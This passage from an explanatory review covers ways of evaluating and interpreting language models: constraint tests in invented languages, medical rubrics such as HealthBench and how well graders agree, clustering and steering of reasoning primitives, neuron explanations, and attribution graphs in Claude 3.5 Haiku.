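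The first group of rules concerned stories, which the models wrote under three conditions. In the first, the prompt asked for an ordinary English story. In the second, it still asked for an English story but included a list of rare letter pairs. In the third, it asked for a story in a new language built from those pairs. The table gives the median share of adjacent letter pairs that came from the list, after the researchers removed text that was not part of the answer.

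| Model | Ordinary story | Rare pairs in the prompt, story in English | Story in the new language |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0% | 0.2% | 56.6% |
| OLMo | 0% | 0.6% | 70.7% |
| Qwen with reasoning | 0% | 2.1% | 62.9% |

Seeing the pairs in the prompt had a small effect and being told to use them had a far larger one, so these models were doing more than repeating unusual text from the prompt. Llama used the pairs so rarely, even in the third condition, that the researchers could not reliably tell its answers there from those in the second.

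In the second group, the models had to add an irrelevant verb beside each main verb, marked with the ending "-qw". When the researchers also asked for the added verb to be unrelated in meaning to the main verb, the paired verbs became less similar in every model. The models also marked fewer verbs correctly.

The third group asked for translations between two invented languages, with about 15 constraints in one task and 17 in the other. In one example, the ending "-qw" marks the past tense in the first language but the future tense in the second, which uses "-jx" for the past. A model that copied the ending would turn a past event into a future one. In the harder task, the answers consisted mostly of digits and punctuation. On a scale from 0 to 1 for similarity to an answer key, the median score was 0.65 for Qwen with reasoning, 0.06 for GPT-4o, and 0 for OLMo and Llama. OLMo's developers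 report a score of 85.6% on IFEval, which tests ordinary checkable instructions, so following those well does not guarantee success with an unfamiliar system of rules.

Some checks establish more than others. A meaningless string of rare pairs would score 100% on the story test. Translations are harder to fake because they have an answer key, although the researchers note that other answers may also be valid. Cleaning the outputs also affects the scores. Qwen's median in the third story condition was only 7.6% before the researchers removed material such as its reasoning in English. The three conditions ranked in the same order before and after cleaning, which makes it less likely that the cleaning produced the result.

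A failure is harder to interpret because, as the researchers point out, a model may represent a rule internally but be unable to produce the right output. The study used three versions of most prompts, but the researchers have not yet analysed whether failures depend on the wording. The models date from 2024 and 2025, so their scores are a poor guide to what newer models can do.

To apply the method to the medical letter, the evaluator could invent a code and explain it in the prompt. For example, "zub" before a drug's name means that the patient should start it, and "zub" after the name means that she should stop. The letter then contains "zub apixaban" and "aspirin zub", and the evaluator requires that:

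- the summary includes the instructions to start apixaban and stop aspirin;
- both instructions reverse if the prompt reverses the two meanings of "zub";
- the code has no effect if the prompt explains it but adds that this letter does not use it.

The second requirement is the most informative because its right answer conflicts with usual medical practice. The evaluator knows the right answer for the coded part, but the rest of the summary is still open-ended. A model could also fail with "zub" and still summarise ordinary letters well.

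### Rubrics

Some qualities of a summary, such as whether the patient will understand it, have to be judged by a reader. A rubric divides that judgement into separate criteria. HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a prominent medical example. According to *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025), it contains 5,000 health conversations, and 262 physicians across 60 countries helped develop it.

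Physicians wrote criteria for the individual conversations and gave each criterion a weight between −10 and 10. Negative weights are for errors and dangerous advice. A language model then decides whether an answer meets each criterion. Hisada and colleagues give the formula for one conversation:

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{points for all criteria met}}{\text{sum of all positive points}}.$$

A small rubric for the medical letter could look like this:

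| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Includes the instruction to stop aspirin | 8 |
| Gives the apixaban dose as 5 mg twice a day | 7 |
| Explains the blood test in words the patient can understand | 5 |
| Advises the patient to keep taking aspirin | −9 |

A summary that meets only the first two criteria scores 15/20, or 0.75. One that gets the dose and the blood test right but advises the patient to keep taking aspirin scores (7 + 5 − 9)/20, or 0.15.

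The rubric describes acceptable summaries but doesn't specify how to produce them. A model that copies sentences from the letter, a model that first lists the drugs, and a doctor all get 0.75 if their summaries meet the same two criteria. The score also doesn't predict what the model will write about the next letter. A rubric is therefore closest to a rule for the correct answer, except that it accepts many answers.

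#### How well graders agree

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on 34 criteria that HealthBench applies to many conversations. In 22.5% of cases, the physicians disagreed about whether an answer met a criterion.

The usual measure of agreement is macro F1. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) defines it as the average of two F1 scores, one for "met" and one for "not met". The average is useful because one verdict is often much more common than the other. In the data that Borgohain and Mariathas analysed, 77% of judgements were "met". A grader that always answered "met" would be right 77% of the time, but its macro F1 would be 0.44, the average of 0.87 for "met" and 0 for "not met".

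OpenAI's grader, GPT-4.1, had a macro F1 of 0.709 when compared with the physicians. When physicians were compared with each other, the score ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation. The model therefore agreed with physicians about as well as they agreed with each other, but this is a modest standard.

Borgohain and Mariathas found more disagreement about criteria with evaluative wording, perhaps because terms such as "relevant" leave so much to the reader. But the wording and two measures of length together explained only about 1% of the variation. The data may not allow a good test, because there were just 34 criteria and most of them were evaluative. Replacing unusually strict or lenient physicians would not reduce disagreement much, because differences between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts.

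Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where the conversation lacked context or was ambiguously worded, compared with 13.4% where the medical question itself was uncertain and 13.2% where there was no uncertainty. For the letter, it may therefore help to tell graders whether the patient has already stopped taking aspirin. But these categories explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so nobody knows how much of the rest comes from individual physicians grading inconsistently.

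Newer graders score higher in the study by Hisada and colleagues, who adapted 79 HealthBench consultations for Japan. Nine grader configurations had a macro F1 between 0.795 and 0.851, compared with 0.756 between two physicians. This comparison favours the models, because the researchers scored them against labels that a group had settled after reviewing disagreements, but scored the physicians against each other. *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning* uses a fairer method, comparing each physician with a reference from two others, with a fourth deciding when those two disagree.

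The best grader in the Japanese study, Qwen3.8-27B, was still off by 0.144 on average when it scored a whole consultation, equivalent to about three points on the 20-point letter rubric. Qwen3.8-27B is a fairly small open model, and GPT-6.1-Sol had the lowest agreement, so a more capable model is not automatically a better grader.

Agreement between human graders also depends on which model's answers they are grading. *ClinConsensus* (2026) compared two groups of physicians on 82,500 decisions about answers from 11 models. Macro F1 was below 0.6 in 5% to 7% of cases for the three models with the highest agreement, but in more than 28% for Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6. An evaluator who compares several models should therefore check the graders on answers from each of them.

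#### Wrong and missing criteria

Graders can agree perfectly on a criterion that is wrong. Hisada and colleagues report that more than a third of the problems they corrected came from the original HealthBench rubrics. One criterion took away eight points for desirable first aid, and one rubric both rewarded and penalised stopping the same medicine.

Other criteria were right only in some countries. In a conversation about chest pain, a translated criterion required answers to give Brazilian emergency numbers. None of 54 answers in Japanese met it, but 48 met the adapted version with the Japanese number. One answer from Claude Opus 5.5 scored 0.51 under the translated rubric and 0.84 under the adapted one. The ranking of 18 models still stayed much the same, so a stable ranking is weak evidence that the individual criteria are sound.

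A rubric can also omit the criterion that matters. Suppose a summary meets all three positive criteria for the letter but adds, "If you miss a dose, take two next time." This advice is dangerous and does not come from the letter, yet the summary scores 1.0.

Farrow, Li and colleagues (2026), in *When Rubrics Fail*, tested how often this happens. They took medical answers from o3, an OpenAI model released in 2025, inserted one error into each, and graded both versions with the same rubric. Clinicians reviewed 117 of the pairs and concluded in 80% of their reviews that the error would change the diagnosis or treatment. Even so, the most common grading result was a tie between the two versions.

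The researchers report a paired AUROC, the share of pairs where the original scores higher plus half the share of ties. If the original scores higher in 30% of pairs, ties in 60% and scores lower in 10%, the result is 0.30 + 0.30 = 0.60. A rubric that always scored the original higher would get 1, and random scores would get 0.5. HealthBench got 0.599. Its rubrics scored the original higher in most pairs for only three of 13 types of error. They often covered treatment errors, but wrong doses and unexpected additions were much harder to anticipate.

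Farrow and colleagues also tried checking each claim in an answer against search results. Among 380 pairs with tied scores, this found about 78% of the inserted errors. But it also flagged claims in 55% of the original answers. Nobody had verified the originals, so some of the flagged claims may have been real errors.

A summary of a letter is easier to grade than medical advice, because the grader can compare every claim with the letter. The criterion "contains no advice that is missing from the letter" would cover the sentence about missed doses even if nobody had anticipated it. Such a general criterion depends heavily on how carefully the grader reads. The evaluator could test this by inserting errors into good summaries, then counting how many the grader finds and how often it objects to the unaltered versions.

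## Finding the primitives from data

Constraints and rubrics don't specify how a model arrives at its answer. If researchers can't list the steps of the procedure in advance, they could look for operations that recur in the model's activity, name them, and test whether the names fit. Eberle and colleagues propose AlgEval, a research programme for doing this. Lippl and colleagues, including three of the AlgEval researchers, tried much of it in AlgoTrace, released in October 2025 and later revised.

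### The AlgEval programme

Eberle and colleagues expect most primitives to be useful in many tasks. Their programme has five steps:

1. Build a library of primitives.
2. Collect simple tasks that need these primitives, such as copying a list without repeats.
3. Build a library of mechanisms that carry out the primitives, such as induction heads, with tools to recognise them.
4. Analyse how primitives combine, and whether the same combinations recur in other tasks and models.
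5. Remove or alter a mechanism (ablation) and test whether the behaviour depends on it.

Researchers add each new primitive to the library, so it can grow, whereas the library for simplifying D-RASP programs was fixed in advance.

The programme does not settle how small a primitive should be. Lippl and colleagues suggest a causal criterion, under which an operation counts as a primitive if an experimenter can make the model perform it. They think "go to the nearest city" meets this criterion but "go to the nearest city, but only from the second city" probably doesn't. What counts as a primitive then depends partly on how precise the experimenter's tools are.

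Eberle and colleagues also point out that written reasoning may be easier to analyse than the activations behind a single answer. Their graph-search study allowed only "Yes" or "No" answers, but AlgoTrace uses models that write out long solutions.

### From a written solution to labelled primitives

Lippl and colleagues mainly studied Phi-4 and its further-trained version, Phi-4-Reasoning. The models solved travelling salesperson problems, logical formulas, competition mathematics and shortest-path problems.

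One travelling salesperson prompt gives the distances between six cities, numbered 0 to 5. The nearest-neighbour heuristic is a simple method that always goes to the closest unvisited city. From city 0 it goes to 5, 4, 1, 3 and 2 and then back to 0, for a total distance of 37 + 26 + 28 + 27 + 32 + 45 = 195. The method doesn't guarantee the shortest route, but it gives a good starting point.

In one passage, a model computes the length of an alternative route, 0, 5, 3, 2, 1, 4, 0, by writing down the six distances and adding them one at a time to get 206. To find the operations in such passages, the researchers ran the text through Phi-4 and saved the vector for each token at layer 17. They then sorted the vectors into 50 clusters using k-means, an algorithm that puts each vector in the cluster whose centre is nearest. GPT-4o labelled the clusters using 50 sample tokens from each, with 15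 tokens of context on either side, and the researchers labelled some by hand.

The table applies the researchers' cluster descriptions to this passage. The descriptions come from two separate clusterings, so the table illustrates the method and is not its output.

| Text | Label | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| "Alternatively" | Generate new path | Comes before a new route |
| "0→5 = 37" | Edge retrieval | Looks up a distance |
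| "Total" | Compute distance | Comes before a sum |
| "206" | Compare or verify | Final total, often followed by a check |
| A later remark such as "not better" | Compare or verify 2 | Compares routes |

The clusters capture more than the words the model writes. When Phi-4 tries every possible route, it sometimes writes the distance before the pair of cities, as in "44 (0 to 1)", so it has to work out which pair comes next and look up the distance in one step. One cluster is active before such lookups but not in the passage above, where the model writes each pair before its distance.

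### How stable the labels are

Lippl and colleagues report strong agreement between GPT-4o's labels and their own, but they list manual labels for only six of the 46 clusters and give no measure of agreement. Some of the matches are also loose. GPT-4o labelled the nearest-neighbour cluster "Selecting best path based on edge weights", which would fit almost any method for finding a short route.

A cluster's label also depends on the wording of the labelling prompt. In a clustering with 100 clusters, GPT-4o labelled one cluster "Punctuation and separators in problem-solving context" when asked about the highlighted tokens, and "Selecting shortest path or edge based on distance" when asked about the whole excerpts. The researchers treat this cluster as a nearest-neighbour primitive, but the first label doesn't suggest that.

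The number of clusters is also a poor estimate of the number of operations. Of the 46 clusters listed, three share the label "Edge weights in path calculations", and a language model classified eight others as linguistic patterns such as punctuation or city names.

To test whether the choice of 50 clusters mattered, the researchers measured how much each pair of responses differed in its use of the clusters, then repeated this with 100 clusters. The two sets of differences correlated above 0.98, so comparisons between whole responses barely depend on which of the two numbers is used. However, two clusterings could agree on which responses are alike and still divide the operations differently. A more direct test would be to give several annotators the excerpts from both clusterings and check whether they find the same list of operations.

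### Comparing Phi-4 with Phi-4-Reasoning

The share of a response's tokens in each cluster gives what Lippl and colleagues call an algorithmic fingerprint. If $f_i$ and $g_i$ are the shares for cluster $i$ in two responses, the distance between them is

$$\chi(f,g) = \sum_i \frac{(f_i-g_i)^2}{f_i+g_i}.$$

For example, a cluster with 12% of the tokens in one response and 2% in the other adds 0.01/0.14, or 0.07.

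On the travelling salesperson problem, Phi-4-Reasoning's responses were very similar to each other. It usually began with the nearest-neighbour route and then tried to improve it. Phi-4's responses fell into two groups. In some it tried every route, and in others it guessed one without refining it.

Phi-4's approach also changed with the size of the problem. It used the nearest-neighbour heuristic more with 13 cities than with six. This makes sense, because from a fixed starting city there are 120 orders in which to visit the other five, but about 479 million for the other 12. A rule describing the model's strategy would therefore need to include the number of cities.

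In the shortest-path task, a cluster for breadth-first search was more common in Phi-4's responses. A search procedure that is hard to find in a model's layers when it gives a one-word answer may therefore be easy to see when a model writes out its steps, although the two studies used different models.

The researchers took the activations for both models' responses from Phi-4, so the fingerprints compare Phi-4's representations of what the two models wrote. They are weaker evidence about how the models' internal computations differ.

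### Steering a model with primitive vectors

To test whether a cluster corresponds to an operation, Lippl and colleagues turned it into a primitive vector, which they could add to the model's activations:

$$v_c = \frac{1}{35}\sum_{(l,h)\in A}\bar z_{l,h}(c), \qquad \tilde h = h + \alpha v_c.$$

Here $\bar z_{l,h}(c)$ is the average output of head $h$ in layer $l$ over the tokens in cluster $c$. The set $A$ contains 35 of Phi-4's 1,600 attention heads. The experimenters add the vector to the residual stream $h$ at one layer, with strength $\alpha$, and measure a matching behaviour.

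The table gives the percentage change in each behaviour compared with no injection. For the two measures of position, a negative number means the behaviour occurs earlier. The "best setting" column gives the largest effect over six layers and several strengths. The next column subtracts the largest effect of adding the vector at the very end of the network, where it can only make certain words more likely. The last column uses layer 17 and a strength of 1.25 for every behaviour.

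| Vector | Behaviour | Best setting | Minus effect on words | Fixed setting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nearest neighbour | Share of routes that follow the heuristic | +56.1 | +33.2 | +0.7 |
| Generate new path | Number of different routes | +143.9 | +73.9 | +58.4 |
| Compute distance | Position of first distance sum | −86.5 | −44.8 | −85.9 |
| Produce final answer | Position of final answer | −81.5 | −63.5 | −60.5 |
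| Compare or verify | Comparison words | +1,103.7 | +1,059.8 | +30.5 |
| Compare or verify 2 | Verification words | +706.5 | +516.3 | −26.1 |

The figures for the best setting are optimistic because the researchers chose the layer and strength after seeing the results. At the fixed setting, their results show that none of the six vectors increased the number of verification words, although the researchers say that only the nearest-neighbour vector failed to produce its behaviour reliably.

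The largest percentages are not the best evidence. At the setting that raised comparison words by 1,104%, the model produced 95.5% fewer different routes and took 85.5% longer to reach its final answer. It may have repeated comparison words without comparing anything new. A comparison vector rebuilt from the 100 words the original made most likely increased comparison words by 2,459%, more than twice as much as the original, so this measure may mostly reflect vocabulary.

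The nearest-neighbour result is more convincing, because a model has to choose the right cities to produce such a route. The vector rebuilt from words raised the share of these routes by 21%, while the original raised it by 56%. But the original had to be added at the right layer to have much effect.

Some vectors also worked in other tasks. A vector from a simple exercise in naming the first item of a path made Phi-4 mention the first city of a travelling salesperson route more often, but not the last city. Vectors from competition mathematics had less specific effects. Four of them, including one for solving equations, increased both the number of routes and the share of nearest-neighbour routes. These vectors may just have made the model keep working on the problem.

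The researchers also tested whether vectors can be combined by adding them. One prompt gave two paths, B-O-Q-D-A and C-W-V, with rewards for certain letters, and asked for the final letter of a path with the highest reward. Y had a higher reward than A but was on neither path, so the answer was A, with a reward of 65. Llama-3-8B could do this task only with worked examples in the prompt. When the researchers added the sum of two vectors, one for finding the last letter and one for comparing rewards, the model did nearly as well without examples. The same approach worked in some other models but not all, so the rule that primitives combine by addition does not hold for language models in general.

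### Whether the model uses a primitive that it can perform

If adding a vector makes a model choose the nearest city, the model can perform this operation, but it may do something else without the vector.

Lippl and colleagues come closer to testing whether the model uses a direction. They subtracted the distance vector, which made the model less likely to compute distances. A more specific test, based on AlgEval's ablation step, would remove only the part of the activation that lies along the nearest-neighbour direction during ordinary runs. If the model uses that direction, nearest-neighbour routes should become rarer while its additions stay correct. Removing a random direction would provide a baseline.

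The choice of attention heads also matters. The researchers selected the 35 heads for their importance in six simple tasks, such as giving antonyms or naming capital cities, so they may have left out the heads that normally help the model find the nearest city.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, included random controls in a related experiment. They studied "thinking" models, which learn to write long reasoning before they answer, and the base models they were trained from. They sorted the thinking models' sentences into categories such as "Applying Known Formulas". For each category, they then trained a vector that pushed the base model towards that kind of step.

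Steering the base model closed about 76% of the gap in mathematical accuracy, on average, for four thinking models trained by reinforcement learning, which rewards a model's own successful answers. It closed only 11% for four models trained to imitate another model's reasoning. Venhoff and colleagues ran controls on two pairs of models. Random vectors of the same length made the base model worse, and the right vectors with randomly chosen categories closed 20% to 28% of the gap, so both the directions and the choice of category mattered.

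Even so, the categories only partly describe how the thinking model reasons, because they don't specify when to apply each one. To decide that, the steered system compares the two models' predictions at every token and, where they differ, uses the thinking model's activations to choose a category.

### Labels for less structured reasoning

None of the four AlgoTrace tasks is open-ended. Lippl and colleagues chose tasks formal enough to compare with known solutions. For example, every competition answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

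Other researchers have labelled reasoning about a wider range of subjects. In *NaturalThoughts* (2025), a Llama model identifies strategies such as backtracking and self-verification in written reasoning about questions from 13 fields, including philosophy, law, and literature and arts. In *Cognitive Foundations for Reasoning and Their Manifestation in LLMs*, Li, Kargupta and colleagues (2025) also included dilemmas and other ill-structured problems. They looked for 28 elements from cognitive science, such as causal organisation and goal management, in 192,000 responses from 18 models and in 1,346 recordings of people thinking aloud.

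Li and colleagues found a common order in successful responses to dilemmas. The response first identified the competing positions, then proposed ways to resolve the conflict, and then considered the consequences of each. Prompting models to follow this order improved the strongest models' accuracy on dilemmas by 18.8 percentage points but made weaker models less accurate. The order doesn't determine which resolution a model will choose.

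The labels in these studies depend on choices people make beforehand or afterwards. *MR-Align* (2025) restricts annotators to 15 labels, including "analogy" and "evaluation". For *TRACES* (2026), a model proposed labels freely and the researchers merged similar ones by hand. *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) requires the annotator to use the higher level, "evaluate", when a step involves both applying a method and evaluating the result. A different convention would change how often each operation appears to occur, even if the reasoning stayed the same.

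Evidence on agreement is limited. In a test of the annotation tool *Annotrace* (2026), two models agreed on 91% of labels, but with only 22 labels, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 71% to 99%. *Are Large Reasoning Models Good Everyday Reasoners?* (2026) includes an example of a response labelled as everyday reasoning in one annotation and as a mixture of everyday and formal reasoning in the other.

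In a more informative comparison, Venhoff and colleagues had a person label 15 categories without seeing the language model's labels. Eight of the person's labels matched the model's exactly, six matched partly and one did not match. The person's labels tended to describe the subject matter ("Calculate physical properties") where the model's described the operation ("Applying Known Formulas"). The researchers acknowledge that their categories are biased towards mathematics, although the questions came from many fields.

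They also repeated the sorting five times from different random starts and matched 93.3% of the categories on average. Two categories counted as a match if the cosine similarity of their directions was above 0.7, where 1 means they point the same way. But the appendix reports that directions within a single run often had similarities near 1. If that was true in this test, a category could have matched almost any other. Comparing randomly paired categories would show how much of the 93.3% reflects real stability.

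Suppose annotators agreed perfectly that a shop's chatbot restates a complaint, then considers its options, evaluates them and decides. This sequence fits both a reply that offers a refund and one that refuses it. A more specific label, such as "checks whether the guarantee has expired", could help predict the decision. A label such as "chooses a fair remedy" would again require a judgement about what is fair.

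### Whether written reasoning reflects the computation

All these labels describe text that a model wrote, which may not reflect how it reached its answer. Eberle and colleagues cite earlier studies in which written reasoning was unfaithful or unrelated to the model's real reasoning, and recommend testing whether the written reasoning causally affects the answer. Reading it for signs of error may not be enough, because Li and colleagues found that models' incorrect reasoning was still highly coherent, whereas people's became incoherent when they went wrong.

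As a simple causal test, an experimenter could change the written total for the 206 route to 186 and let the model continue. If the model compares written totals, it should now choose this route over the nearest-neighbour route, which totals 195. If it still rejects the route, it may have recalculated the total, or the comparison may not depend on the written number.

A written step may affect the answer and still leave most of the computation undescribed. "37 + 31 = 68" is one step in the text, but the model may produce the 68 with hundreds of small heuristics. A rule about the written procedure can still be useful if it treats addition as a single operation. An experimenter could change "the guarantee has expired" to "the guarantee is still valid" in the chatbot's written reasoning and check whether it then offers a refund. If this change reliably leads to a refund offer across many complaints,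 the written check is part of how the chatbot decides, even if nobody can describe how it chooses the words of its reply.

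## Descriptions in words and graphs

An experimenter can edit a reasoning step such as "the guarantee has expired" only if the chatbot writes it out. To describe activity inside the network, some researchers use ordinary language or diagrams where formal rules would be too long. They write a sentence about each neuron or feature, draw a graph of the features that contributed to one output, or train a model to describe an activation in words.

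Sharkey and colleagues divide reverse engineering into three steps: breaking a network into parts, describing what each part does, and testing the descriptions. Descriptions in ordinary language are easier to write but harder to test. A skip-gram rule determines exactly where a feature should be active, whereas with a description like "responds to complaints", the reader has to judge.

### Sentences about neurons

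Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023), in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, dealt with this problem by using a language model as the reader. GPT-4 gets excerpts of text with a neuron's activation on every token, and writes a short explanation such as "words for damage". A simulator, also GPT-4, then gets the explanation and some text without the activations, and estimates how active the neuron is on each token. The score is the correlation between the real activations $r_i$ and the simulated ones $s_i$:

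$$\rho = \frac{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)(s_i-\bar s)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (r_i-\bar r)^2\,\sum_i (s_i-\bar s)^2}}.$$

In an invented example, a customer writes "Parcel came late with cracked lid", and the simulator works from two different explanations:

| Token | Real activation | "Words for damage" | "Words for anything wrong with a delivery" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parcel | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| came | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| late | 4 | 0 | 7 |
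| with | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| cracked | 8 | 10 | 9 |
| lid | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **Score** | | **0.88** | **0.97** |

For "words for damage", the formula gives 60/√(56 × 83.3), or 0.88, even though the explanation misses one of the two words that activate the neuron. An explanation that covered only "late" would score 0.29, because the strongest activation has the most influence on the correlation. The score also stays the same if the simulator doubles all its estimates, so it doesn't measure whether the estimates are the right size.

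OpenAI published GPT-4's explanations for all 307,200 neurons of the largest GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 of the explanations scored at least 0.8. The vast majority scored poorly, and GPT-4's explanations were worse than those people wrote. Scores improved when GPT-4 generated possible counterexamples and revised its explanation after seeing the neuron's activations on them. A low score may mean that GPT-4 missed the pattern or that no short sentence describes the neuron, for example because it responds to many unrelated things or to something people have no word for.

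A description's score depends only on what activates the neuron, not on what the neuron does next. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The neuron might make a capital letter more likely or help to count sentences, but the description "active on full stops" would get the same score in both cases.

### Stricter tests and cheaper sentences

In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (2023), Huang, Geiger and colleagues put GPT-4's explanations through two harder tests. In the observational test, a neuron has to be active on all texts that refer to the concept in its explanation, and on no others. To test the explanation "words for damage", a tester would try "dented" and "torn" as well as near misses such as "late".

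The intervention test treats the explanation as a claim that the model uses the neuron to represent the concept. Suppose a tester copies the neuron's activation from "The lid is cracked" into a run on "The lid is blue". If the model uses this neuron to represent damage, it should then be more likely to continue the text as if the lid were broken.

Even the explanations in which GPT-4 was most confident had high error rates and little or no causal effect. The error rates are direct evidence against the explanations, but the limited causal effect is weaker evidence, because Bills and colleagues had described only what activates the neurons. If a model spreads a concept over many neurons, changing one of them may do very little, even if the explanation of that neuron is accurate.

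Much of the later work describes sparse autoencoder features instead of neurons, and the descriptions have become much cheaper to produce. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) introduced an automated framework for writing them and applied it to several models. EleutherAI, a research group that publishes open models and tools, estimates that describing 1.5 million GPT-2 features costs $1,300 with Llama 3.1, compared with about $200,000 for earlier methods.

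Reliability has improved less clearly. EleutherAI reports that language models' explanations are similar to people's. But in *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) generally found human labels more reliable than automatic ones, and their own labels were sometimes wrong too. One feature in Claude 3.5 Haiku responds when the model adds a number ending in 6 to one ending in 9. The researchers first thought, from examples of text, that it responded to any sum ending in 5, such as 7 + 8.

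They could tell the two apart because addition is orderly enough to plot a feature's activity for all 10,000 pairs of numbers from 0 to 99. Nobody can list every possible complaint to a shop, so a similar mistake about an "angry customer" feature would be much harder to notice. Examples of when a feature is active also don't show what keeps it inactive, which is why Friedman and colleagues prefer to derive rules from the weights.

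### Building an attribution graph

Even accurate sentences about single features would not explain how the features combine to produce a reply. Attribution graphs are an attempt to trace these combinations for one output. Ameisen and colleagues start by building a replacement model, in which a cross-layer transcoder takes the place of the MLP layers. A transcoder resembles a sparse autoencoder, but instead of rebuilding its input, it learns to predict what an MLP layer would compute from that input. In the cross-layer version, each feature responds to the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the predicted MLP output at that layer and every later one:

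$$a^{\ell} = \mathrm{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\,x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\,a^{\ell'}.$$

Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ holds the activations of that layer's features, and $\hat y^{\ell}$ is the predicted MLP output. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero. Training rewards accurate predictions and penalises activating many features at once. The largest transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku has 30 million features, of which about 235 are active on an average token.

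For a smaller research model with 18 layers, the best version of the replacement chose the same next token as the original in only half of the test cases. The researchers left out easy cases by using only tokens that the original predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence, so agreement on ordinary text would probably be higher.

To study one prompt, the researchers add the difference between the real and predicted MLP outputs as error nodes and fix the attention weights at their values from the original run. The corrected model then gives exactly the same output as the original on this prompt. This match is not evidence that the features describe the real mechanism, because the error nodes would make up the difference however bad the transcoder was.

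The nodes of the graph are the active features, the prompt's tokens, the errors and the likely outputs. The connection from a source $s$ to a target $t$ has the strength

$$A_{s\to t} = a_s\, w_{s\to t},$$

where $a_s$ is the source's activation and $w_{s\to t}$ is the weight between them on this prompt. If a feature has an activation of 3 and a weight of 0.5, it adds 1.5 to the target's input. Because the researchers have fixed the attention weights, the target's total input is simply the sum of its incoming connections.

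The graph for even a short prompt can have millions of connections, so the researchers prune it. They rescale the connections into each node so that their absolute values add up to 1. To measure a node's influence, they multiply the strengths along each path from the node to the output, then add up the results. For example, a path with strengths 0.5 and 0.4 contributes 0.2, and a direct connection of 0.1 brings the total to 0.3. By default they keep the nodes responsible for about 80% of the total influence, which removes around nine nodes in ten.

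Pruning a graph further makes it easier to read but leaves more out. A completeness score measures roughly the share of the important nodes' input that the remaining features and tokens account for. In one graph for an acronym, the score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with the default 55, and 0.58 with 27. A person then groups similar features by hand, such as three that respond to "digital" in different contexts, because no automatic method worked well enough. The published diagrams are therefore simplified and depend partly on that person's choices.

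### Checking a graph

The graph describes the replacement model, so the researchers test it by changing features in the original model. For the prompt "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the graph has a path from "Dallas" through "Texas" to "Austin". If the original model works the same way, suppressing its "Dallas" features should weaken the "Texas" features and make "Austin" less likely. Lindsey and colleagues found both effects. When they replaced the "Texas" features with "California" features from another prompt, Claude 3.5 Haiku answered "Sacramento".

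In a broader test, Ameisen and colleagues compared the influence of one feature on another in the graph with the effect of removing the first feature from the original model. The rank correlation was 0.72, so the graph predicts fairly well which effects will be large. It is less reliable for effects that span many layers. One layer after a change, the replacement model and the original respond in similar directions, with a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the differences grow considerably over further layers.

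Some of the agreement in these experiments is automatic. The researchers hold the MLP outputs fixed up to a chosen layer, apart from the change they are testing, so the direct effects before that layer have to match the graph. They also usually try several layers and report the one with the largest effect. Lindsey and colleagues therefore treat changes in the model's actual output as the most important evidence.

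### Planning a rhyme

Writing the second line of a rhyming couplet is an open-ended task, because many lines would work. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". They took the most probable token at every step, and the model continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

In the graph, "rabbit" traces back to the line break before the second line, although the researchers had expected the model to write most of the line before looking for a rhyme. Features for the sound of "it" activated features for two possible last words, "rabbit" and "habit". The "rabbit" features then raised the probability of that word at the end of the line. They also contributed to the word "like", through features that are active before comparisons, so the planned ending helped shape the middle of the line.

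Interventions supported this account. When the researchers suppressed "rabbit" at the line break, the model wrote a different line that ended in "habit". Similar changes at other tokens did not have this effect. The researchers also added the features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the added word in 70% of cases. For example, after a first line about moonlight, adding "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green."

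In one published example, the model ended a line with "hare" after the researchers added the "rabbit" feature. The feature may therefore represent the animal as well as the word, in which case "plans to end with 'rabbit'" describes it slightly inaccurately.

The graph explains a good deal about one line, but it doesn't provide a rule for the next poem. A rule such as "at the line break, choose a rhyming word and write towards it" leaves open which rhyming word the model will choose. We can't use the graph to predict that word for a new first line, because its connection strengths come from this prompt. The rule may not even apply, since the researchers found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the others, the transcoder may have lacked the right features, or the model may not have planned.

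Likewise, a graph for the word "refund" in one reply to the kettle complaint might connect it to features for the broken lid and the guarantee. A researcher would need another graph, or an experiment on many complaints, to find out whether those connections also determine the model's next decision about a refund.

### Why graphs are hard to combine into rules

Combining many graphs would be easier if the same features appeared in all of them. Ameisen and colleagues wrote twelve prompts that Claude 3.5 Haiku completes with "during" and looked for a feature active on all twelve, but each "during" feature responded only in some of the contexts. Larger transcoders had even narrower features. A rule about "during" would therefore have to list several features and explain when each applies.

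The researchers also tried working from the weights between features, which don't depend on the prompt. Many of the largest weights connect features that are never active together, so these weights have no effect on real text. Weighting the connections by how often both features are active removes much of this interference, but it can also hide a feature that keeps another one inactive. The approach worked best when they considered only features that are active on two-digit addition. Two-digit addition has a small, complete set of inputs, which an open-ended task doesn't have.

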